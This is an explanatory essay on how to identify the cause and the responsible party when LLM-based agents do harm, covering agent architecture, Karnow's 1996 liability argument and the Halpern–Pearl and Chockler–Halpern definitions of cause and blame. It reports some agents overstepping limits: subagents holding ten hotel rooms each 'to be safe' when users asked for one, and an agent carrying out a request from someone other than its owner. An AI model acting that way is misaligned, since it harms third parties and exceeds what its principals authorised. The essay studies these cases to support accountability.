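# Software agents that act for users, and the difficulty of finding the cause and the causer when they do harm

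## Software agents, the parties behind them, and the two questions asked after harm

A software agent is a program that receives a goal, then chooses and carries out steps towards it on someone's behalf. A user might ask it to find a flight, answer a customer's complaint or fix a piece of code, and the program chooses which sites to open, which forms to fill in and when to stop. The best-known agents now on sale run on large language models, the AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that also power chatbots such as ChatGPT.

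While a chatbot mostly does harm through a reader who acts on its output, an agent can do harm with nobody in between, as Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of thirty widely used products. Two questions follow: which event caused the harm, and which person or organisation is behind that event? After a road accident, skid marks and a number plate often answer both. After an accident with an agent, both can be hard to answer, because many parties supply, alter and connect the hardware and software it runs on, and because people hand over more work than they can check. This worry is older than language models. Karnow (1996) predicted in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* that networks of cooperating agents would leave courts unable to identify a responsible cause.

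### How an agent works

There is no settled definition of an agent. Karnow, a lawyer writing when the web was new, defined an agent by where it runs, as a program that starts on one computer and executes on another, often without its user knowing when or where. Newer definitions focus on how much the program does unaided. Staufer and colleagues included a product in their survey only if it works with little supervision, pursues a broad goal by breaking it into parts, changes things in the world as well as conversing, and handles vague instructions across a range of tasks. That last condition would probably exclude a program that can only book hotels, which is reasonable in a survey of general-purpose products but irrelevant to a user who loses a hotel room because of such a program.

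Tracing harm depends more on how an agent is built than on how the term is defined. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a language model with two layers of software around it. The harness passes input to the model, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and services. Together they run a loop of three steps (plan, act, observe) that repeats until the task is over. The study does not count a system without this loop as an agent.

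A traveller, for example, types a request for a train to York on Friday morning for under £60. The harness sends this text to the model, along with a list of available tools. The model outputs more text, in this case a call to a timetable search with the date filled in. The harness reads the call, runs the search and adds the results to the model's next input. The model then outputs a call to a booking tool for the 8.15. The harness sends the booking, either immediately or after the traveller approves it, depending on how somebody set it up. The seller's computer returns a confirmation, the harness adds it to the model's input, and the model produces a closing message.

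The model produced only text. The traveller has a ticket because the harness sent a request to someone else's computer. When people say the agent "planned" the trip, they mean, as Reid and colleagues put it, that it produced outputs we would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

Writers disagree about what the word "agent" covers. Reid and colleagues include the model. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves the word for the coordinating software and treats the model and the tools as services that other parties provide. Under the second definition, the agent is responsible for accepting any behaviour the model recommends, because the recommendation has no effect until the coordinating software acts on it. So "the agent made the mistake" can refer to two different pieces of software, and possibly to two different companies.

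A harness can store what passes through it as a trace, which is a record of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and messages. A trace of the train booking would run to a page or two. Longer tasks produce longer traces. They also produce more agents, because an agent can start another, called a subagent, to do part of its task. The subagent runs its own loop with its own inputs. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-overs from the person who wanted something done, through agents and subagents, to the final action. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) sketches a typical chain, in which a person delegates to a coordinating agent, which delegates to several teams of other agents.

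Chains like that are still less common than the literature might suggest. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few had deliberately connected their agents to one another. Coding tools were the main exception, since they already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Elsewhere, agents tend to interact by accident, through a calendar or document that several of them can change. These accidental interactions can still cause trouble, for example when two agents that never exchange a message try to book the same seat.

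### Who supplies and steers an agent

Even the train booking involves six kinds of party.

| Party | What it supplies or decides | In the train booking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | Sets the goal and gives access to accounts and money | The traveller |
| Deployer | Puts the agent into use and decides what it may reach | The company that offers the travel assistant |
| Model developer | Trains the language model | The AI company whose model the assistant runs on |
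| Tool provider | Runs a service that the agent calls | The timetable search, the payment service |
| Platform operator | Runs the place where many people's agents do business, and sets its rules | The ticket marketplace |
| Owners of other agents | Set the goals of the agents that this one meets | Other travellers after the same seats |

Different parties on this list can be the principal, the person or organisation that authorised the agent and for whom it acts. In the train booking, the principal is the traveller. When a bank puts an agent on its website to answer customers, the principal is the bank, although the customers are the ones using the agent.

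In practice, one party can fill several of the roles in the table, and several parties can share one role. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that pursues open-ended requests. A private person who runs it on a home computer is both user and deployer, and has no compliance department to ask for permission. A company that lacks the skill to build an agent can buy one from a specialist supplier, whose engineers may then tailor it to the company's systems. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes supply chains in which several deployers work on the same model, in sequence or side by side.

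The parties are harder to tell apart because sources define "deployer" differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the European Union's AI Act distinguishes providers of general-purpose models, providers of AI systems, and deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applies the Act's test, under which the deployer is whoever used the system "under its authority", so a journalist who tries out a product already on the market counts as its deployer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* defines the deployer as the firm that adapts a model to a particular use. Two people could therefore agree on every fact of an incident and still name different deployers. Reserving the term for the organisation that puts the agent into use and decides what it may access at least keeps it from covering users as well.

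Each of these parties also has only partial knowledge, and none controls the whole chain from developer to user. A model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular setting, which is why *Regulating AI Agents* holds that risk management cannot end with the developer. Deployers make those connections, and they are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. Users know best what they want the agent for but may know nothing about how it fails.

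*Agents of Chaos* (2026) discusses a case in which an agent carried out a request from someone other than its owner. Those who might be at fault include that person, the agent, the developers of the framework that gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer's command line, and the provider whose training left the model open to that kind of escalation. The paper finds no clear way to assign responsibility under current designs. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* instead places final responsibility on the end user, for having used the whole chain of services. That rule may be workable, but it assigns responsibility without establishing what happened, and it is of little help when there are many users and each asked for something harmless.

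The same problem arises on a larger scale on platforms built specifically for agents to deal with one another, where an agent may pick up its strategy from thousands of others. *Operational Agency* (2026) concedes that harm of this kind may not trace back to any single person's choices. It proposes looking at the platform operator as well, arguing that letting agents interact without limits or moderation is a decision about safety that a court can judge.

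### Two questions that come apart

Reid and colleagues separate two uses of the word "attribution". Causal attribution means finding which agent and which step caused an outcome, while principal attribution means finding who authorised the agent that acted.

Suppose a wholesaler discovers that everything in its online catalogue is priced at one cent. The server's log contains the exact request that changed the prices, the minute it arrived and the session it came from, but the login belongs to an account that forty client firms share. The wholesaler knows the cause but can't tell whose agent sent the request. Suppose instead that five of the wholesaler's own agents maintain the catalogue by passing a spreadsheet from one to the next, and none of them keeps a record of what it received. The wholesaler then knows that the agent responsible is its own, but can't tell which of the five entered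 the wrong figure.

Something close to the shared-login version happened in 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face had no standard way to use the attack traffic to identify OpenAI as the responsible company and ask it to intervene. The connection emerged only when two investigations met. Detecting and even stopping a harmful action did not reveal whose system had produced it. *Who Owns This Agent?* acknowledges that human intruders create the same difficulty. Agents make it more pressing because they act at machine speed across many systems, sometimes when no operator meant any harm.

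An engineer who wants to prevent a repeat needs the cause and can often do without the owner's name. Someone who wants compensation needs to know whom to claim against, and will usually have to show the cause too. The two questions can also depend on each other. For example, *Whose Risks Count?* assigns the role of upstream provider to the supplier of the part that failed or through which the harm acted, so the part must be identified before its supplier can be.

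Some harms also cannot be traced to a single faulty step, even with a complete record, because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause them and none was decisive. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation.

### The hotel case

In a list of things that might one day go wrong, Karnow imagined an agent that blocks out five floors of a hotel at Christmas, "just to play it safe". His example involves one agent and one hotel, whereas in the hotel case, also invented, the same excessive caution is spread among parties who do not know each other.

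Fifteen travellers who do not know one another want to stay in the same hotel on the same weekend in December. Each asks an assistant, an agent of the kind that consumers already use for errands, to get one room, and each assistant starts a subagent to book it. The subagent for one traveller, Ana, places a hold on ten rooms through a booking platform to be safe, which the platform allows. The other fourteen subagents set out to do the same.

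All fifteen settling on ten rooms is less of a coincidence than it looks. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on one of three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini), and agents that share a model tend to share its oddities. Reid and colleagues warn that a flaw copied across a population of agents shows up in all of them at once.

The hotel has 120 rooms, all free when the first subagent reaches the platform. Fifteen subagents try to hold 150 rooms in total. The first twelve, including Ana's, take every room, and the last three get nothing. A wedding party that was counting on rooms for its guests finds the hotel full and loses bookings worth $30,000. No traveller had asked for more than one room, and the platform's rules permitted every hold.

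## The 1996 argument that distributed agents defeat causal tracing

Karnow, a former federal prosecutor who practised computer law in San Francisco, would have expected the wedding party to fail in court. He presented a summary of his argument at DEFCON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas, the year before he published it in full. The argument concerns tort law, the rules that let people sue whoever is responsible for harming them, whether or not they have a contract. He thought no new legal test would keep these rules working once networks of agents ran much of the economy.

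Put as premises, his argument goes like this:

1. Digital systems are growing too complex for people to run by hand, so people hand decisions to agents.
2. An agent is useful only if it is free to decide in ways that nobody foresaw, and some of those decisions will do harm.
3. The decisions come from many interacting programs with different authors, and the programs change as they run.
4. To hold anyone liable, a court must pick a legal cause out of all the contributing causes, mainly by asking who should have foreseen the harm.
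5. In such an ensemble no participant could foresee the particular harm, and no component lasts long enough for a court to pick it out.

He concluded that tort law cannot assign the harm to anyone.

### Why useful agents would do harm

Karnow supported the claim about complexity with counts. A typical car, home or office contained no small controller chips in 1970 and about 100 in 1990, and forecasters expected 300 by 2000. Personal computer operating systems had grown from under 100,000 lines of code to about ten million in fifteen years. He admitted that these measures were somewhat arbitrary. It mattered more to him that banking, trade and entertainment were moving onto networks that no single operator, programmer or user understood as a whole. People who had to use these networks would welcome a program that could navigate them on their behalf. His simplest example is a travel program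 with access to its user's phone calls and calendar. It matches several calls to one area code with a trip planned for Friday, then, without being asked, books a flight and perhaps a hotel room.

He drew on the work of Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist whose experimental programs worked by analogy, to argue that such programs must sometimes do harm. In Hofstadter's programs, a great many small fragments made tiny, partly random decisions about which features of the input mattered, and an answer emerged from these decisions with no central part in charge. Over repeated runs, such a program gave mostly sensible answers and very occasionally a bizarre one. Hofstadter thought that a program had to be able to go down crazy paths to find insightful ones.

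Karnow used the word "pathology" for decisions that are both unpredictable and destructive in a way nobody intended. Unpredictable decisions that aren't destructive may be just what the user wants. He distinguished pathologies from bugs because removing a bug improves a program, while removing every possibility of pathology would also remove the judgement that people wanted the agent for. Karnow gives little reason to think that Hofstadter's small experiments show how software that runs an airport would behave, beyond suggesting that these programs were precursors of commercial ones. Even without that evidence, he can argue that some failures are certain because nobody can test even simple software completely.

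### "Processing environment" and "polymorphic"

In Karnow's account, a decision seldom comes from a single program. He preferred the term "processing environment", meaning all the code and data that affect the result, wherever they are. One reason is that programs consist of smaller pieces, such as shared libraries and settings files, which several programs may use. Another is that computers store data and instructions in the same form, so a programmer can often get the same change in behaviour by altering either. For example, if an agent buys whatever a price list marks as cheap, someone can change what it buys by editing the list, without touching the agent.

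"Polymorphic" means changing in form. Some computer viruses alter their own code to escape detection, and Karnow expected agents to alter theirs to get a job done, perhaps until their owners no longer recognised them. He also stretched the word to cover all programs. He reasoned that data can serve as instructions, so a program whose code never changes is still polymorphic if its data keep changing.

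Karnow himself says that many ordinary computer errors are easy to trace to somebody's negligence. If ordinary programs are polymorphic too, polymorphism can't be what stops courts from finding the cause when agents do harm. His argument depends on the narrower sense of the word, in which code alters itself as it runs and the version that did the damage may be gone by the time anyone looks for it.

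He had no such worry about expert systems, the older programs that do one specialised job, such as medical diagnosis, often by applying rules supplied by human experts. He put the neural networks of his day in the same group. Trainers might show a network pictures of healthy and diseased organs along with the right answers, let it adjust its internal weights until it was right often enough, and then fix the weights. Its users have no idea what the weights mean, but they know what the network is for. If someone uses a program for diagnosing car engines on a sick person, we know whom to sue. So he thought a black box was no obstacle to tracing as long as the program had one job, one location and known limits.

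### Choosing a legal cause

Even a complete list of causes would not settle who pays. A court asks whether the defendant's act was a cause in fact, which roughly means that the harm would not have happened without it. Too many things pass that test, so the court also looks for the proximate cause, the one on which the law bases liability. Karnow illustrates the choice with a factory that tests matches in a fireproof room full of inert gas. One day oxygen leaks in while a match is burning, and the factory explodes. After most fires we would blame the match, but matches burn all day in this factory, so we are tempted to blame the leak.

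Courts mostly choose by asking what a reasonable person should have foreseen. The answer shifts with public opinion. Bars once had no liability for drunk customers they watched drive away, but now they may. An unforeseeable event that comes between the defendant's act and the harm can count as a superseding cause, which frees the defendant from liability. Courts have sometimes treated fog and floods this way, and Karnow wanted them to treat the pathological decisions of agents the same way.

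He thought the usual method of choosing a cause would not work here. Nobody could have foreseen the particular decision, and the components behind it would be constantly starting up, changing and dropping out, so a court could not single out one of them as the match or the leak.

### Alef, the imagined air-traffic system

Karnow illustrated his argument with a hypothetical system called Alef, which guides aircraft in and out of a region of sky and the airports below it. He lists eleven kinds of module. Some take in radar signals, runway sensor readings and pilots' voices. Others fetch aviation rules, the weather, and each aircraft's speed, fuel and load from hundreds of separate sites. One kind supplies rules of thumb, such as which runway to use in a crosswind, and another holds goals, such as saving fuel or reducing noise for neighbours. Other modules secure electricity and communication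 lines or exchange messages with pilots (in an emergency Alef may fly the aircraft itself). A programming module can write new subroutines and so change what the other modules do.

Alef's agents come from many sources. Aircraft and radar manufacturers supply some, pilots program others for their own planes, staff in control towers and weather stations add more, and existing agents write some themselves. The agents run on aircraft, airport vehicles, satellites and ground computers, and they join and leave all the time. Alef may also solve the same problem differently from one day to the next, so that a jet arrives over one waypoint on Monday and another on Tuesday.

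Karnow says in a single sentence that Alef might misread a near-collision, taking an aircraft's rapid loss of height as a sign of fuel problems. Hofstadter's account of analogy suggests how this could happen. Alef's modules might compare the drop with earlier cases and find that the closest match is an aircraft that was running out of fuel. The software would then give more weight to data that fit this match and might discard data that don't, such as the position of the other plane. Karnow does not say what would happen next, but Alef might send the aircraft to the nearest runway, back through the traffic it had just missed.

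It would be hard to name the faulty part. The sensors reported the height correctly, and the rule connecting sudden descents with fuel trouble may always have been right before. The mistake came from a combination of agents that had perhaps never worked together before, some of them possibly new. After the accident, engineers could add what Karnow calls a global constraint, a fixed rule that overrides the system's decisions. But he argued that they would not know beforehand which constraint they needed, and that a system with enough constraints would no longer be worth having.

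### Alef's operator

Still, the Alef case has an obvious defendant, the organisation that is responsible for traffic in that airspace and chose to manage it with Alef. Contissa (2011) writes that in real air traffic management, liability falls mainly on the operators responsible for traffic control and navigation, although he expected heavier automation to raise new legal problems. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests a similar rule for agents in general, which would put liability on those who design, deploy and supervise them.

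Karnow could reply from his own article. He would agree that the decision to run Alef is a cause in fact of whatever Alef does. But he held that liability requires a foreseeable type of harm, and the operator could foresee only that something would go wrong one day. He also thought it sensible to impose liability on people who can avoid the injury in future, and he saw no way for any particular person to avoid this one, short of banning intelligent agents. The operator also does not control the whole of Alef, since new parts arrive with every aircraft.

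Karnow's point about divided control is a good one, but his point about foreseeability fails on his own definition, because a collision is the type of harm that air traffic control exists to prevent. A bizarre route to the harm does not necessarily excuse anyone. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes a case in which a court imposed liability for a petrol explosion that a burning rat had set off. The operator also does not have to choose between banning Alef and leaving it unrestrained. Karnow concedes that constraints are a matter of degree, and an operator can know that aircraft should keep a minimum distance apart without waiting for an accident.

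He also mentions, in discussing the match factory, that a court might find the business so dangerous that anyone who runs such a plant must pay for the damage, negligent or not. He never quite explains why a court could not say this about Alef. His best answer would be that the operator is only one of many parties whose agents took part, and that making it pay for all of them would be a policy decision, not a finding about causes. That is true, but by his own account courts make policy decisions whenever they choose a proximate cause.

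So Alef is a poor example for his conclusion, even if the conclusion holds for other systems. The hotel case is a better one, because no organisation set out to manage the rooms through fifteen assistants. The nearest thing to an operator is the booking platform, which allowed the holds but did not choose the assistants or set their goals.

### The forecast and today's agents

Karnow expected useful decision-making programs of this kind within a decade. They took closer to three decades, but parts of his forecast now seem ordinary. His travel program resembles a current product. He assumed that agents would create other agents as needed, and coding tools now start worker agents to divide up a job. He also expected a single task to run through software by many authors, as even the train booking does. Alef still has far more agents working together than most existing systems, since few firms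 yet deliberately connect their agents.

Karnow's argument describes agents that move between computers, and that part turned out wrong. One of his models was Telescript, a programming language from the company General Magic. A Telescript program could stop partway through its work, move to another computer with its data intact, and continue there. Computer scientists called such programs mobile agents. Interest in them was growing in the mid-1990s (Carzaniga, Picco and Vigna 2007), but it did not last. Vigna (2004) listed ten reasons for their failure, although simpler kinds of travelling code were in wide use by then, such as the queries that one computer sends to a database on another.

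Today's agents mostly run in one place and send requests to other people's computers, as the harness did in the train booking. This removes one of Karnow's difficulties, since a deployer can know where its harness runs and keep a trace there. The deployer may still see little of what happens on the computers that receive the requests.

His division between safe and troublesome technology is also out of date. He put neural networks on the traceable side, along with expert systems, because each network had one narrow task and did nothing useful outside it. That reasoning still makes sense, but the language models behind current agents are neural networks without that limit. Their weights do normally stay fixed while an agent works, however, and the text that goes into the model changes from step to step. So they are polymorphic mainly in the stretched sense that covers every program. An agent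 that writes and runs new code comes closer to the narrow sense, but a harness can save that code too.

In the hotel case, a subagent may shut down as soon as it has placed its hold, but the platform has to record the hold and the account that made it in order to honour the hold. The wedding party could know exactly which accounts took which rooms and still be unable to say which account caused the loss.

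Karnow treats two problems as one. Sometimes a court can't find out what each component did, and sometimes it knows but has no good ground for choosing among them. His proposed compensation scheme, the Turing Registry, would pay only after establishing that one of its certified agents was a cause in fact of the disaster, so he must have thought that the facts could sometimes be found out. His argument is therefore strongest as a claim about choosing between known causes.

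### Facts and law in the argument

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical predictions about what people will delegate, how agents will behave, and how the software will fit together, so evidence can count for or against each of them separately. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) thinks that talk of autonomous and unpredictable machines misleads lawyers, but agrees that the main challenge for liability is causation spread widely between human conduct and harm. On that view, even if Karnow's second premise failed, the third would still present a serious problem.

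Premise 4 is a claim about American law in particular. Most of the cases Karnow cites are American, many of them Californian. Gabison and Xian point out that tort law varies among American states and among members of the European Union, and that courts usually apply strict liability, which does not depend on fault, to abnormally dangerous activities and to many product claims. Karnow considered strict liability and correctly answered that the victim must still prove cause in fact. But proving that an agent was involved is the easier half of the task as he describes it.

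The fifth premise mixes questions of fact and law. The factual questions are whether anyone can predict what an ensemble of agents will do and whether its components last. The legal question is how closely a prediction must match the harm for the harm to count as foreseeable. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, disputes the facts, arguing that unpredictability results from developers' choices and is not inherent in advanced AI. *Acting with AI* (2026) is closer to Karnow, arguing that if neither party can foresee the specific mechanism of harm, proximate cause becomes in practice a fiction that courts apply afterwards. It accepts that a more general kind of foreseeability can show that somebody owed a duty of care, but finds that this does not establish how a court should divide the fault among several parties.

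Lawyers who accept much of the factual picture can still reject the conclusion. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law needs targeted refinements, not a fundamental overhaul. In his later work on robots, *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence*, Karnow (2013) still doubted that negligence or strict liability would reach the companies that sell or use autonomous machines, though he allowed that the machines' behaviour might one day become easier for tort law to handle.

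The hotel case shows how much depends on the legal half of the fifth premise, because the result changes with how specifically the harm is described. The platform will find it hard to deny that someone should have foreseen cautious assistants holding more rooms than their users needed. But the wedding party will probably lose if it has to show that someone should have foreseen fifteen strangers' assistants each trying for ten rooms on the same December weekend.

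## What it means to be a cause when many agents act

The wedding party must prove that an agent's conduct was a cause in fact of the harm before foreseeability matters, and it could lose its case at that first step. The proof may seem easy when one agent has misbehaved, but in the hotel case fifteen subagents all did the same thing, and none of them counts as a cause under the ordinary test.

### Where the but-for test fails

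An event is a but-for cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If a booking agent enters the wrong date and its user misses a train they would otherwise have caught, that error is a but-for cause. A harm can have many but-for causes. Karnow describes a drowning in which one person kicked the victim into the water, another failed to supervise the children, another failed to call for help, and the victim couldn't swim. If the victim would have survived had any one of these been different, each is a but-for cause, and a court may hold any or all of the people liable.

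The but-for test gives the wrong answer when each of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose two security agents at an online shop detect the same odd login, and each orders the website to shut down in the same second. If one had not given its order, the other's would still have shut the site down, so neither order is a but-for cause of the lost sales. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

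In pre-emption, one cause produces an effect before another can produce the same effect. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses the standard example, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's, which is just as well aimed, reaches the same spot. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, yet nearly everyone would say that she broke it. The same thing happens at the shop if one agent's order takes the site down a second before the other agent's order arrives.

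Omissions create the opposite problem, because the test counts far too many of them as causes. A payment agent might send a supplier's money to a fraudster after a checking agent skips its job of comparing the account number with the supplier's record. The money would have been safe if the checking agent had made the comparison, so its omission passes the test. But the bank could have phoned the supplier, and any other program with the power to block the payment could have blocked it. Their inaction passes too, and the test gives no reason to single out the checking agent.

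### The hotel under the but-for test

Fifteen assistants each asked the hotel for ten rooms, and twelve such bookings fill it. If Ana's subagent had never asked, the thirteenth subagent would have taken her ten rooms. The same is true of every other request, so no single request is a but-for cause of the full hotel. Each traveller could truthfully tell a court that the wedding party would have lost its rooms anyway. If the court accepts this from all fifteen, it has to conclude that no assistant caused the loss, even though the assistants together obviously did.

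The full hotel is therefore a case of diffuse causation. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can produce failures outside any one organisation's controls. The failed but-for test reflects the same problem, since a company that had stopped its own assistant from over-booking that December would not have helped the wedding party.

The full hotel does have but-for causes further back. If the platform had limited each traveller to seven rooms, the fifteen subagents could have held only 105, so the platform's permissive rule is a but-for cause. So is any flaw that at least four of the subagents share. If four of them asked for ten rooms because of the same quirk in the same language model, without the quirk they would have asked for one room each, and the total would have been 114. Halpern gives an abstract example with the same structure, in which one event sets off two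 others and either of those is enough for the outcome. The first event is a but-for cause of the outcome, but neither of the later two is.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes a Downstream Principle, which picks out whoever accepts a request. It compares that party to a person catching a ball, who decides whether it gets caught because nobody can force the catcher to hold on. The platform was downstream of all fifteen requests and could have refused some of them, so the principle picks out the platform. This agrees with the but-for result, but the principle would have picked out the platform even if refusing a request could have made no difference. It works better as a rule about who ought to check than as a test of causation.

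Finding these causes doesn't settle who is liable, because a court must still choose a proximate cause. The fifteen requests also seem to have played some part in the hotel being full, but the but-for test doesn't show what that part was.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of cause meant to handle such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern's 2015 version, which is simpler and stricter, keeps the but-for question but lets us ask it while holding some other facts as they actually were.

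The definition uses a model, M, made up of variables and equations. For the shop, O₁ is 1 if one agent orders a shutdown and 0 if it doesn't, O₂ is defined the same way for the other agent, and D is 1 if the site goes down. The equation D = max(O₁, O₂) means that either agent's order is enough to take the site down. A context, u, fixes everything determined outside the model, such as the odd login. The definition covers models without feedback loops, so the context is enough to work out the value of every variable, one after another.

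The notation needs a little explaining. The symbol φ stands for the effect, and X = x for the proposed cause, which may consist of several variables at once. "(M, u) ⊨ φ" means that φ is true in model M and context u. "[X ← x′] φ" means that φ would be true if we set X to x′ by hand and let the equations determine the rest. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

1. **Both happened.** The proposed cause and the effect are facts: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
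2. **A change would have prevented the effect, with some facts held fixed.** There is a set of variables W, whose actual values are w, and an alternative value x′, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. The symbol ¬ means "not".
3. **Nothing is superfluous.** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions. Without this, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would be a cause of a forest fire.

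If W is empty, the second condition is the but-for test, so every but-for cause counts as a cause. When a cause consists of several variables, Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause", and he thinks the things we ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

When the two orders arrive together, changing O₁ alone leaves the site down, and so does changing O₂ alone. Holding the other order fixed doesn't change this, because the other agent did send it. Changing both orders keeps the site up, so the cause is the pair, and each order is part of a cause.

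For pre-emption, the model has to include whose order took effect, since that is the difference between the two agents. E₁ is 1 if the early order shuts down the site, and E₂ is 1 if the late one does. The late order works only if the early one hasn't, so in this case E₂ is 0. If we hold E₂ at 0 and take away the early order, the site stays up, so the early order is a cause by itself. No facts we could hold fixed would make the shutdown depend on the late order.

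The 2001 and 2005 versions let us show that Suzy's throw was a cause by supposing that Billy had not thrown, although he had. They then needed an extra condition to stop the same reasoning from making Billy's throw a cause. Halpern's version lets us hold other variables only at their actual values.

### Any four requests

In the hotel case, let Rᵢ be 1 if subagent i asks for ten rooms and 0 if it asks for none, with i running from 1 to 15. The effect is F = 1, a full hotel, and it occurs if at least twelve of the R's are 1.

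If we change any four requests to 0, the eleven that remain take 110 rooms and leave ten free. If we change only three, the remaining twelve fill the hotel, whichever of them we hold fixed. So any four requests together are a cause, and no smaller set is. There are 1,365 ways to choose four requests from fifteen, so the full hotel has 1,365 causes in this model, which leaves out the platform's rule and any shared flaw. Each request, including Ana's, is part of 364 of these causes.

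American lawyers have a similar idea in Richard Wright's NESS test, under which an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Any twelve of the fifteen requests are sufficient to fill the hotel, and each is a necessary element of its set of twelve, so all fifteen requests count as causes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, showed that a formal version of the NESS test agrees with the earlier Halpern–Pearl definition under conditions that all of Halpern and Pearl's examples satisfy.

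The definition can treat unequal contributors differently. In Halpern's pollution example, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, and the fish die. If it takes 120 kilograms to kill them, each company is a but-for cause. If it takes 50, the companies are a cause only together. If it takes 80, the company that dumped 100 is the cause and the other is not part of any cause, although Halpern notes that the law would typically treat the smaller polluter as a contributing cause too. Similarly, a subagent that asks for one room in a hotel that others have overfilled could be left out of the cause.

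### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Being part of a cause is still a yes-or-no matter, so it doesn't distinguish a vote for the winner in an 11–0 election from one in a 6–5 election. To distinguish them, Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an event's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote already decides the result, so k is 0 and the vote has degree 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each vote has degree 1/6. Chockler and Halpern note that people call the cause "diffuse" in a case like this.

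In the hotel case, the request from Ana's subagent would have mattered if three other subagents had not asked, so k = 3 and the request has a degree of responsibility of 1/4. Each of the other fourteen requests has the same degree.

These degrees are not shares, since fifteen quarters add up to 3.75. If each traveller paid a quarter of the $30,000 loss, the wedding party would collect $112,500. The total also depends on how many subagents took part, because each would have degree 1 if there were exactly twelve and 1/9 if there were twenty. So every new over-cautious assistant reduces the responsibility of all the others, which is strange if "responsibility" has its everyday meaning. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often does not reduce a defendant's responsibility just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have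 been a better name, and it would have been, because the number measures how close an event came to being decisive. For example, the only voter in a 1–0 election has degree 1, and so does each of the hundred winners in a 100–99 election, although the only voter did more.

So far everyone has known all the facts. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame brings in what a party believed before acting. To calculate it, we list the situations that the party thought possible, find the degree of responsibility that its action would have in each, and take the average weighted by probability:

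degree of blame = Σ (degree of responsibility in a situation × probability of that situation)

In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if all ten marksmen think the bullet is equally likely to be in any of the rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

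Suppose Ana's subagent assumed that nobody else would hold spare rooms. Ten rooms can't fill this hotel, so its degree of blame is 0. If it thought it equally likely that all fourteen others would do the same or that none would, its degree of blame is half of 1/4, or 1/8. If it was sure that exactly eleven others would ask for ten rooms each, its degree of blame is 1, more than its actual responsibility, because it believed it was taking the last free rooms.

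Talking about what a subagent was sure of is a bit odd. The program may never have estimated how many others were booking, and Ana had no reason to think about it. Chockler and Halpern also allow blame to be measured by the beliefs someone should have had. A doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure has a degree of blame of 0 by his own beliefs, but a high one by the beliefs he should have had. They expect lawyers to argue over which set of beliefs to use. A deployer that runs thousands of copies of an assistant has much better grounds than Ana for expecting the copies to act alike. But the formula can only give the degree of blame that follows from a set of beliefs, so someone still has to decide whose beliefs count and what they should have been.

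### Caused by everyone and no one

Karnow held that when an ensemble of agents goes wrong, all participants cause the error and none of them does. This seemingly paradoxical claim conflates situations that the definitions distinguish.

In the Alef example, the error may have required every one of several contributions, such as the sensor reading, the rule about sudden descents and the program that applied the rule. If so, each contribution is a but-for cause with degree 1, and it is wrong to say that none of them caused the error. A court may prefer fewer causes, but the drowning case also had several.

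Karnow also discusses two people who fire the same type of weapon towards a victim. One bullet kills, and nobody can tell whose it was. This resembles the firing squad. Exactly one shot caused the death, so "all" and "none" are both wrong, and we lack the evidence to tell which shot it was. Much of the trouble with agents will be like this if several of them could have sent a harmful command and nobody recorded which one did.

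His claim is closest to true in the hotel case, where no request is a cause by itself but every request is part of one. Even there, the paradox goes away once we say what we mean by a cause. It takes four requests to make the difference, and a sixteenth assistant that booked a room across the street is not part of any cause. So a court that knew all the facts could settle causation, but it would not know how to choose among fifteen equal contributors.

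### What goes into the model

These conclusions can change if we model the hotel differently. The R's record which subagents asked for rooms but not which ones got them. The first twelve got rooms and the last three did not. Suppose we add fifteen variables for whether each subagent's hold succeeded, and keep the three failures fixed, as we kept E₂ fixed in the shop. Without Ana's request, only eleven holds would remain and ten rooms would be free, so her request is a cause by itself. The same is true of the requests from the other eleven subagents that got rooms. The last three subagents' requests are no longer part of any cause.

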